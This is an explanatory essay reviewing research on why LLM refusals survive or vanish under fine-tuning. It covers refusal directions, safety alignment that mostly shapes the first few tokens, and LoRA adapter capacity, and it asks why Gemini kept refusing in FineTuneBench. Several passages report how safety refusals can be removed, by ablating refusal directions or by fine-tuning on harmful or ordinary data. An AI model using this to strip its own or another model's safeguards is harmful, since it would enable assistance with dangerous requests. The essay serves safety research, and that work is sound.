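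The single direction is probably a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that refusal depends on cones of directions, any of which can produce it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen loosely grouped features that consistently influence refusals of harmful requests. Researchers may be able to control refusal by manipulating one direction even if the model normally uses other mechanisms too.

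### Recognising harm and refusing to help

The harmful instructions in this method are also the ones that the models refuse, so the difference between the averages could reflect a model's recognition of harm, its tendency to refuse, or both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal by studying harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that end the user's message.

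At the end of the instruction, the states grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept looked like other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused, and the same request looked like the harmless ones that the model accepted. Within only a few tokens, then, the state shifts from mainly reflecting what the request is to mainly reflecting what the model will do about it.

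The researchers also computed a harmfulness direction from the first position. Adding either this or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

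This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgement, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word and the direction could simply be promoting it. In comments on their online summary of the work, the researchers accept that the direction is shallow in this sense and mostly leads the model to produce the words of a refusal.

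They also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal for harmfulness. A fine-tuned model that has stopped refusing may therefore still carry a signal that a request is harmful. A vendor could use that signal in a separate safety filter, but testing the signal can't replace testing the model's behavior.

The researchers suggest a possible reason why refusals may disappear across many topics at once. Refusal directions are more consistent across categories of risk than harmfulness directions are, so training that weakens refusal in one area could weaken it in others too. They leave testing this to future work. *HARC* (2026) also found the harmfulness and refusal directions separable, and tried to remedy this with a fine-tuning method that ties them together.

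### The first few tokens of the answer

Safety refusals mostly begin with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

Whether a model refuses depends largely on these openings. The researchers gave the base versions of both models the first words of a refusal to continue. With no such opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma one to 85.4%. When the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A text predictor that has just produced an apology will usually go on apologising, because such text normally continues that way. Instruction tuning can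 therefore make a base model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

To see whether instruction tuning really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared tuned and base models token by token on harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

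Here $p(v)$ is the tuned model's probability that the next token is $v$, and $q(v)$ is the base model's. $D$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so the tuned models differed from the base models mainly in how they started their responses.

Instruction tuning can make harmful answers rare just by making their opening tokens unlikely, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and then continues it in a certain way with probability 0.2. That answer has a probability of 0.1. If instruction tuning cuts the probability of the start to 0.001 and doesn't change the probability of the continuation, the answer's probability drops to 0.0002. But if something later restores the probability of the start to 0.5, the answer's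 probability returns to 0.1.

The researchers attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example replies don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In preference training, the model learns from scores on its own replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, the training has almost no harmful openings to penalise.

Even harmless training data from a customer could undo a model's refusals. Training on replies that start with a direct answer makes a refusal's opening words less likely, at least on similar prompts. When Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a chat model on harmful examples, its refusals soon disappeared, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

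Safety training can reach beyond the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages, compared with a standard form of preference training, raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's measure. A model's internal states also carry information about harm after it has begun a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open a reply into the middle of an answer and found a clear signal of harmfulness at those tokens, much stronger than at the answer's ordinary tokens. The signal grew clearer as the answer went on. This fits the finding of Zhao, Huang and colleagues that a model can register harm and answer anyway.

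### Do the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism?

So far the two kinds of refusal look different, since one depends on whether a name is familiar and the other on whether a request is harmful. They could still share the later steps that produce the words "I'm sorry, but".

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly. It computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, using the same subtraction as Arditi and colleagues. Some sets contained requests that call for safety refusals. Others contained requests that the model can't fulfill, that treat it as a human being, or that leave out information it would need.

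The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions formed one cluster, and the directions for missing abilities and missing information formed another.

But adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The style of the refusals differed by direction. A sparse autoencoder showed that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, and that certain kinds also have features of their own.

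The difference was clearer when the researchers removed a direction. After they removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the other groups. When they instead removed a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets, refusals of every kind fell.

Refusals seem to be best described as having a shared core with separate triggers. None of the 11 sets consisted of questions about unfamiliar names, so we can't tell from this result whether the description fits the refusals in FineTuneBench. The result does suggest that training that makes a particular name familiar removes a trigger for knowledge refusals and should leave safety refusals alone, while training that weakens the shared core should reduce both kinds together. The survival of Gemini's knowledge refusals is therefore only weak evidence that its safety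 refusals would survive too.

Knowledge refusals may have the same split between judgement and behaviour that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found for harm. An online research post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a clear internal representation of whether a question can be answered, separate from its tendency to decline. If so, a model can answer a question that it internally represents as unanswerable.

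### Does instruction tuning install refusals or strengthen them?

Base models refuse some harmful requests before any instruction tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, counted replies that began with phrases such as "I can't" and found that the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The instruction-tuned version refused 98% of the harmful requests and 0% of the harmless ones. The base model therefore already responds differently to harmful and harmless requests, though not very reliably.

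One likely source of a base model's refusals is ordinary text, in which people often decline to help with crimes or say that they don't know how. Newer base models may also have learned to refuse from chatbot replies that ended up on the web. Those replies can't easily explain the results for Llama 2, because Meta's main training data for it ends before the release of ChatGPT. Its 7B base model still gave no harmful answer to about 31% of the instructions from Qi and colleagues, but not all of those responses were refusals, since a base model can also fail to give a harmful answer by rambling.

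If instruction tuning only strengthened an existing mechanism, the base model's refusal direction should also control refusals in the tuned model. Du and colleagues tested this with directions from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The table gives the results in the fully tuned model.

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
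|---|---|---|
| no change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| base model | 95% | 8% |
| supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| the fully tuned model itself | 1% | 100% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect and pointed a very different way from the other two. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three versions, and a direction taken from one version worked in the others. Du and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the refusal direction but largely preserves how the model represents truth.

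The evidence for a new mechanism is a little weaker than the table suggests. Even in the base model, removing the base direction reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, although adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Researchers may get a poor estimate of the refusal direction from a model that seldom refuses. Adding the base direction to the version with supervised fine-tuning only made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the direction still affected refusals after that training. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a tuned model's direction controlled refusals in its base model.

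Lindsey and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it will advertise either product alone. The model's features for particular dangers are mostly active on the kind of text used in pre-training. They feed into more general "harmful request" features, which are mostly active in chats. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pre-training, and that fine-tuning then links them so that any of them can trigger a refusal.

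On this view, instruction tuning mainly adds connections between things the model already learned. Knowledge refusals fit this pattern, since the unknown-name direction that Ferrando and colleagues found in a base model also drives refusals in the chat model. Later training could remove a refusal by weakening those connections without erasing the model's knowledge of harm or its ability to recognize unfamiliar names.

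### Do models resist changes to earlier training?

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Ji, Wang and colleagues, argues that models hold on to their pre-training and resist the instruction tuning that teaches them to refuse. The paper therefore doesn't support the idea that a model will keep its refusals through further fine-tuning because it learned them earlier.

The argument starts from the amount of data. Ji and colleagues treat a model as a way of compressing all the data it has learned from, which is reasonable because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. They then ask what happens when a small new dataset disturbs the model. Under their assumptions, the model's fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

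$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $|D_1|$ is the size of the pre-training data, $|D_2|$ is the size of the instruction-tuning data, and each $\Delta$ is the change in how well the model fits that dataset. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times as large, the model's fit to the instruction-tuning data changes 1,000 times as much. The researchers compare this to two springs in a row, where the softer one stretches further under the same force.

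The derivation assumes the model fits all the datasets at once, but a real model trains on them in order, with the customer's data last. It also assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers call their main theoretical limitation. The experiments are therefore more informative than the formula.

In the first experiment, they gave base models one pass of supervised fine-tuning and saved three copies along the way. They then trained later copies on replies from earlier ones, and vice versa. The later copies had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 on safety data. The loss also depends on how predictable each copy's replies are, so it doesn't measure resistance alone.

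The second experiment is closer to refusals. The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies and then on far fewer unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model getting close to its pre-trained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

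This theory predicts that refusals fade under further training. When asked about an invented name, a pre-trained model guesses, as Claude did with pickleball, so a model that drifts back towards pre-training should start guessing again. Gemini's replies about fictional people went against this prediction. But the two cases are not quite comparable, because Ji and colleagues deliberately reversed the earlier training, while most customers train on something unrelated. The theory also describes what happens when training changes the model. Gemini scored near zero on the questions it was trained on, so it is unclear whether Google's service changed it much.

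## Was the vendor's fine-tuning too weak to override the refusals?

Wu and colleagues guessed that Google's fine-tuning mechanism was too weak to overcome what Gemini had learned in instruction tuning. "Too weak" could mean that the adapter had too few weights to store the new facts, or that it had enough weights but training barely changed them. The refusals may also have survived for reasons unrelated to the strength of the training. The training questions and answers may have been poorly suited to teaching the facts, the researchers' test questions may not have reached the tuned model in the right form, or something may protect refusals in particular.

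### The case for weak fine-tuning

Before FineTuneBench came out, people already suspected that vendors' fine-tuning was weak, especially OpenAI's. In 2024 OpenAI charged customers for training and using a tuned model but not for storing it. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so keeping a full copy for every customer would be expensive. An adapter with 3 million weights takes up only 6 megabytes. Critics concluded that OpenAI was training a light LoRA adapter. They argued that such an adapter can bring out an ability the model already has but can't transform the model, and that a failed fine-tuning job is therefore poor evidence of what the model can learn.

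Attempts to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo chess also led one commenter to suggest that OpenAI's adapter might be underpowered. Even after fine-tuning, the model still made more illegal moves when its prompts presented the game as a conversation, with one move per message, than when they listed all the moves in one block.

Research on LoRA gives these critics some support. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA taught the model less but preserved more of its earlier abilities. After instruction tuning on code, the model scored 0.414 on tests of those abilities with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter. The adapter's rank controlled how much the model forgot. If further training also makes a model forget refusals, a small adapter should preserve more of them.

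*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) adds that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, so the difference doesn't come only from learning less. However, at high learning rates, LoRA models sometimes forgot more than fully tuned ones, so using LoRA does not guarantee that a model will keep its earlier training.

The bigger problem with this argument is that it was aimed at OpenAI, whose models did learn the facts about fictional people in FineTuneBench. If OpenAI uses a light adapter, that is enough to override a knowledge refusal. Zhao and colleagues also taught Gemini 1.5 itself about fictional people using LoRA. So if Google's fine-tuning was too weak, the use of LoRA alone doesn't explain why.

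### Was the adapter too small?

The 150 answers about fictional people contain very little information. An answer that picks out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities carries 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. An age or a favourite colour carries less than that, and an invented city name like Wokoxiber carries more. With 10 bits as a rough average, the whole dataset needs

$$150 \times 10 = 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

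Now consider an absurdly small adapter, with rank 1 and attached to a single matrix of 4096 by 4096. It has 8,192 weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, the adapter could hold

$$8{,}192 \times 2 = 16{,}384 \text{ bits}$$

This is almost 11 times what the answers need. Real adapters usually cover many matrices. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, enough for 6 million bits at the same rate.

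This calculation is crude, and its weakest point is the 2-bit figure. Allen-Zhu and Li got that figure by training models from scratch on invented biographies, with each fact appearing 1,000 times. With 100 exposures per fact, it fell to about 1 bit. Gemini was trained on each fact in FineTuneBench at most 30 times.

An adapter on a frozen model might also store less per weight than a whole model can. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Knowing English doesn't help predict random tokens, so whatever the tuned model can predict about them must come from that training. On a tiny model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored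 2.0 to 2.5 bits. So 2 bits per weight is a fair estimate for adapters too, if they train for long enough.

An adapter's position in the model can greatly affect how much it stores. A language model's layers contain attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token's internal state separately. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues found that an adapter on the MLP matrices stored 2.27 bits per weight, while one of almost the same size on the attention matrices stored 0.53. Google doesn't publish where its adapters go. If they covered only attention, they would hold much less than their size suggests, though even at 0.53 bits per weight the tiny adapter could hold about 4,300 bits.

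The sum also leaves out what it takes to override the model's existing predictions. Before any training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits on average to encode a random sequence containing only 704 bits of information, because it strongly predicted ordinary text. An adapter had to remove that excess before it could store anything measurable.

A refusal adds to the bits the adapter needs in the same way. Suppose Gemini's tendency to refuse made the right answer a million times less likely than it would be under a blind guess. Undoing this takes about 20 bits per question ($\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$), or 3,000 bits if the adapter has to do it separately for all 150 questions. That raises the total to 4,500 bits, which still fits in the 16,384. If the adapter were also in the worst position, the total would slightly exceed its capacity, but that assumes a single matrix. One change that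 weakened the refusal for all unfamiliar names would also need far fewer bits.

An adapter that is too small should also fail gradually. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B a phone book of invented names and numbers, with LoRA adapters of rank 2 to 1,024. At every rank, accuracy fell as the phone book grew, and it fell earlier for lower ranks. A Gemini adapter that was a little too small should therefore have learned some of the 25 people and done better on the code dataset, which had only 50 questions.

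Giving an adapter far more data than it can store can stop it from learning anything. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs, a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 54% of the information in 3,200 random sequences, but nothing measurable when they gave it 6,400. The larger set contained about 8 bits per trained weight, while the data on the fictional people contains about 0.2, even for the adapter on a single matrix. Gemini's adapter is therefore very unlikely to have run out of capacity.

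### Were the updates too few or too small?

Even a high-capacity adapter will learn little if training barely changes its weights. The size of that change depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, and LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning.

The best evidence on this comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The company, which sells a fine-tuning service, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tried many learning rates for each. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets as long as the adapter covered all the layers, especially the MLP matrices, and did not run out of capacity. But LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under 100 steps.

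Short runs may need the higher learning rate because LoRA trains slowly at first. In the correction $BA$, the matrix $B$ starts at zero, and while it is still close to zero, changes to $A$ barely affect the model's output. Training speeds up as $B$ grows, but a short run spends much of its time in the slow phase.

A larger adapter would not necessarily have helped. In the usual form of LoRA, the correction is a sum of $r$ simple pieces, divided by $r$:

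$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

where $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i$ is a row of $A$. At the first step, training changes every piece by the same amount on average. Sixteen pieces divided by 16 give the same expected correction as one piece divided by 1. Thinking Machines Lab found that learning curves for different ranks were so similar early in training that its researchers worried a bug had made the program ignore the rank. A customer who tries to get rid of a refusal by choosing a larger adapter may therefore see no difference until much later in training.

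For the same reason, the best learning rate changed little with rank, by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports instead that the best rate shifts whenever the rank changes. If so, a vendor that uses one base rate for every rank will probably have a poor setting for some of them.

A vendor could also get the learning rate badly wrong. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*, a guide for users of its service, people who switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA often keep their old learning rate by mistake, which would make it about 10 times too low. There is no evidence that Google did this, but Google doesn't publish its base learning rate, so outsiders can't rule it out.

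The number of steps is uncertain too. If Google's service used a batch size of 32 instead of one, 30 epochs came to only about 150 steps. Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't fix this.

Thirty exposures should have been enough for an adapter with reasonable settings. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, using questions much like those in FineTuneBench. One asked for the code of "user80400", and the answer was 49. A rank-4 adapter trained for about 750 steps stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code after 12 exposures. For eight-digit numbers, it stored 18.9 of 26.4 bits after 12 exposures and 23.8 after 48. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not check whether this model tended to refuse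 such questions. Still, Gemini's failure to learn almost anything from 30 exposures suggests that each exposure changed it very little.

Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 on each fact thousands of times and used no learning rate multiplier. If their base rate was the same as the one customers got, Gemini could learn at that rate but needed more training than Wu and colleagues gave it.

One objection is that Gemini's scores in FineTuneBench stayed flat between 1 and 30 epochs. If the updates were merely small, shouldn't the scores have started to rise? Not necessarily, because a model's visible answer changes only when the right answer overtakes its strongest rival. Suppose that training raises the score of the right answer by 2 relative to the rival's. This multiplies the odds between them by $e^2$, or about 7.4:

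| Situation | Right answer before | Rival before | Odds before | Odds after | Visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plausible guidelines | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 3.7 | changes |
| Confident refusal | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.008 | still a refusal |

In this invented example, the model has learned the same amount in both cases, but a tester who reads only the answers would conclude that it learned a guideline and nothing about the person. The model would stop refusing only after the score had risen by about 7, since $\ln 950 \approx 6.9$.

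Gemini's results fit this pattern somewhat. It did best on the medical guidelines, giving 16% to 26% of the trained answers, and much worse on fictional people and code. Wu and colleagues suggest that models tend to assign some probability to several medical recommendations already, so training only has to change which is most likely, whereas a renamed function requires learning a completely new name. The GPT models had more trouble memorising the medical answers than any other answers, so these questions were not simply easier.

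The medical scores may overstate what Gemini learned. A model that sometimes gives the old guideline and sometimes the new one might give the old one when the researchers select questions and the new one when they test it, even without training. The researchers also reported the best of five results, which favours lucky runs. With 50 questions, 16% is only 8 right answers.

Even so, if the vendor's fine-tuning was too weak, the most plausible reason is that its updates were small or insufficient. That can explain why Gemini learned almost nothing in one study and a great deal in another, without assuming the adapter was too small.

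### Do question-and-answer pairs teach facts badly?

The format of the training material was probably not the problem, even though isolated questions and answers are very different from the text in which a model learned most of its facts. The GPT models memorised almost the whole of the same file, and Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary prose, which is closer to that text, was one of the worst formats for Gemini.

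According to common advice, fine-tuning works well for teaching style and poorly for teaching facts. To test the claim about style, Zhao and colleagues rewrote chatbot replies in 10 tones, including sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic, and trained a separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 to 700 conversations in each tone. Another model matched the tuned models' replies to the correct tones 96% of the time, far better than Gemini's 11% on facts from Wikipedia articles.

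These two experiments differ in more than style and facts, so the researchers varied each difference separately. They presented the same kinds of facts as questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopedia articles or reasoning problems. They then tested each tuned model in six ways and kept only test questions that a model could answer when the prompt contained the relevant information.

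Questions and answers were close to the best training format for every test except multi-step reasoning. They beat articles even when the test was to fill in a missing fact in an article. The researchers gave each format about the same amount of text and a similar density of facts, so a difference in information does not explain why articles did worse. The model learned facts about an outside person or object about as well as facts about a character it was supposed to play.

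Back and colleagues saw the same advantage in models with public weights. They trained adapters on recent research papers and used a model to grade the answers. Replacing the original text with generated questions and answers raised the score from 3.2 to 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.6 to 5.4 for Qwen3 8B. Adding summaries and rewritten versions helped a bit more.

Numbers may have made FineTuneBench harder, but they were probably not the main obstacle. Three of the six facts about each person are numbers (weight, height and age), and Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini learned numerical facts less reliably than other facts. It usually got the order of magnitude right but not the number. In one case it said a legal campaign had 912 donors instead of 578. If numbers had been the main obstacle, though, Gemini should have learned most of the jobs and favourite colours, and its total score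 would have been far above 5%.

FineTuneBench used a single wording for each question, which could plausibly explain poor generalisation, but it can't explain why Gemini failed on the exact questions it was trained on.

### Did the right model answer, in the right format?

A fine-tuning job can succeed and still seem to fail if the tester's questions never reach the tuned model. After training, the vendor gives the customer an endpoint, an address to which the customer's program sends its questions. If the program uses the original model's address by mistake, the original model will answer. Scores should then not change with the number of epochs, and the replies should look the same as before training.

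This is close to what happened with Gemini. The paper compares scores before and after training only for the yes/no and comparison questions about fictional people. Gemini's scores on these rose or fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, or 3 to 8 questions out of 150. Asking the same untuned model twice could easily produce differences that large. The medical scores don't prove that Wu and colleagues queried a tuned model, because an untuned model could also have got some of those questions right.

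The length of the refusals also suggests that either the training was very weak or the replies didn't come from a tuned model at all. Every training reply about a fictional person was very short, such as "126" or "gold", but the refusals attributed to the tuned Gemini models were still whole sentences that began "There is no known person or thing called". Gemini picked up styles easily in the experiment with tones, although Zhao and colleagues gave it several times as much training for each tone. If the adapter had learned most of the training data and only the refusals had persisted, one might expect them to be shorter at least.

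There is no positive evidence that Wu and colleagues used the wrong endpoint. They ran both Gemini models on four datasets, so the mistake would have had to affect all of them, which a single line in a shared program could cause. The paper doesn't report a check that would rule it out.

The vendor's software may also put different markers around the user's message in training and in use. The tuned model then receives an unfamiliar prompt, and the adapter may have less effect. The chess results suggest that prompt format can matter a lot even after fine-tuning. But GPT-4o mini answered 98% of the news questions after the researchers had reworded them and changed the general instructions at the start of the prompt. A well-trained model can evidently handle a moderate mismatch, so a mismatch would explain the refusals only if it were severe or the training were also weak.

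Safety filters are the least likely cause, since they were off and would not be expected to produce a sentence about an unknown person even if they had been on.

### Are refusals specially protected?

If refusals were unusually hard to train away, Gemini should have learned normally wherever it had no reason to refuse. The code dataset tests this, because each model already answered its questions with the old function names instead of refusing. Neither Gemini model memorised any of the new names.

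This is the strongest evidence in FineTuneBench against the idea that instruction tuning had made the refusals especially durable. Gemini seems to have failed to learn in general, so it answered as it would have without the fine-tuning. It refused questions about fictional people and presumably gave the old function names on code questions.

The code result doesn't rule out some protection for refusals. When a model learns almost nothing, we can't see whether it would have learned refused questions more slowly than others. A vendor might, for instance, add its own examples of refusals to every customer's training file to preserve safety refusals. This could also protect knowledge refusals, such as those for questions about imaginary farmers, if the two kinds share part of their mechanism.

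Any such protection in Gemini 1.5 must have been limited, because Zhao and colleagues got the model to answer questions about fictional people. In *Illusory Safety*, a February 2025 report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could remove most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety refusals.

Wu and colleagues were therefore probably right that the fine-tuning was too weak, at least as they used it. But it was also too weak for renaming a function, so their results are no reason to blame the instruction tuning in particular. The main alternative is that their questions never properly reached a tuned model, in which case the experiment didn't test Google's fine-tuning.

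### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could settle most of this with the original 25 people and a few extra training runs. Gemini 1.5 is probably no longer available for tuning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash would work. Repeating the runs on a Gemma model would also help, because researchers could control every setting and read the probability of the right answer directly, so they would notice progress that doesn't show in the model's answers.

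The researchers should use the first run to check that the tuned model is the one answering. They could add the same meaningless word, such as "brindlecot", to the end of every training reply. The habit is simple and all 150 examples include it, so even fairly weak training should instil it. If the word never appears, they should check the endpoint and the prompt format, then raise the learning rate. If it appears but the refusals remain, the adapter is working and the other explanations are worth testing.

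They would then change one thing at a time and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals after each run:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter too small | adapter size from 1 to 16, with the same learning rate and epochs | the larger adapter learns more people, and its advantage grows as the researchers add people |
| Updates too few or too small | more epochs or a higher learning rate, with the same adapter size | the refusals give way without a larger adapter |
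| Unsuitable training format | the same facts as short articles, with the same amount of text | Gemini learns more from the articles |
| Wrong endpoint or prompt format | the address or the format of the test questions | the meaningless word and the trained answers suddenly appear |
| Protected refusals | questions that the model refuses, compared with questions it answers wrongly | the model learns the new answers only where it did not refuse |

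A confident refusal takes more training to overcome than a hesitant wrong answer, even if refusals have no special protection against fine-tuning. For the comparison in the last row, the researchers should therefore pair each refused question with one that the model answers wrongly but just as confidently, and make sure that the right answer starts out equally unlikely for both. They can match these probabilities precisely with Gemma. With Gemini, they could ask each question many times before training and choose those that always get the same wrong answer.

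The researchers would put both questions in a pair into the same training file, repeated the same number of times. If the refusal and the wrong answer disappear after about the same number of training steps, the refusal was just another confident answer. If the refusals last many more steps than the wrong answers, something does protect refusals. The researchers could then repeat the comparison in a Gemma model before and after its instruction tuning to find out whether that training is responsible.

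## Do "I don't know" answers survive other kinds of further training?

Gemini's refusals survived, but that looks like an exception. When researchers fine-tune models with public weights, using methods they fully control, the models usually stop saying "I don't know", even about topics that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, ran the experiment closest to FineTuneBench. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on facts new to both models: invented contracts, invented authors, or news from the first half of 2025. Before training, Llama declined to give the address of a company in one of the contracts because the companies "appear to be fictional", much as Gemini did when asked about the fictional people.

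After training, both models reproduced the taught answers almost perfectly. The researchers then asked 187 questions about other made-up things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport, and had people judge whether the replies admitted ignorance. None of the replies did after full fine-tuning, and 0% to 15% did after training with a rank-8 LoRA adapter, depending on the model and dataset. A small adapter was therefore enough to remove most refusals, both about the taught facts and about other made-up things.

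### Learning new facts

Much of the research on this problem starts from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). They asked PaLM 2-S, an earlier Google model, questions about people, places and works. They repeated each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they trained the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

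The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had memorised all the training data and did worse on the test. When its accuracy peaked, a model trained only on unknown facts could still answer 96% of the questions it had originally known best. After 50 epochs it could answer only 56% of them.

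A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the file. If half of the examples in the file are unknown, learning only the known half gives accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half too lowers it to 36.4%.

PaLM 2-S was a base model, and the study counted wrong answers, not refusals. It still shows that new facts can take many epochs to learn even when training works normally. That could explain part of Gemini's poor performance, although the GPT models memorised facts about the same fictional people.

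*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models lose old facts when they learn new ones. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, learning 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by about 15 percentage points. Training only on known facts did not cause a similar drop.

The damage came mainly from interference between similar names. The researchers taught the model which country each of a set of made-up places is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on facts about codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model were instead learning to produce an answer whether or not it knows one, as one theory holds, both kinds of facts should have done similar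 damage.

This is good evidence about why models forget facts, but they may stop refusing for a different reason. Shen and colleagues' models also stopped declining after training on news about real people, whose names look nothing like the nonsense words in the test questions. A general habit of answering explains this result better than interference does.

When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention matrices, the model answered 95% of the known questions in the file but learned only 1% of the new facts. If Google's adapters covered only attention, this might help explain Gemini's low scores. But Kaplan's model did learn the answer format, whereas Gemini kept replying in full sentences.

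### What a model answers when it doesn't know

A fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions seem to copy the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can reduce its loss by learning what such answers usually look like.

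In the training data for one multiple-choice experiment, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C.

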